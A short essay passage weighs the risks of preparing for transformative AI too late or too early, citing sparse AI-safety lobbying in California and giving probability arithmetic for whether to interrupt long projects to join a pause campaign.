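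The opposite mistake is to prepare for transformative AI to arrive late, and so become irrelevant if it arrives early. It has not arrived, so nobody can have suffered the full consequences of this mistake, but there have been smaller losses of the same kind. Much of the policy work that assumed a Democratic president lost its audience in January 2025, though because of an election rather than AI. By November 2026, on Jurkovic's count, only 15 full-time workers were trying to influence AI safety laws in California, where most leading American AI companies are based, and the investigators at OpenAI lacked good methods for overseeing many agents at once. More attention to the near term in 2024 might have helped with both.

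These losses are much smaller for someone who can change back. Suppose a person interrupts a six-year project for six months to work on a pause. At an annual chance of 6 percent, the project's chance of finishing in time falls from 69 to 67 percent. At 43 percent a year, it falls from 3.6 to 2.7 percent. Abandoning the project would reduce either chance to zero. A researcher whose employer will hold the job open can therefore reasonably join a six-month campaign on quite modest evidence that it will help. A funder who would have to dismiss a trained team needs much stronger evidence, because hiring and training another could take years.
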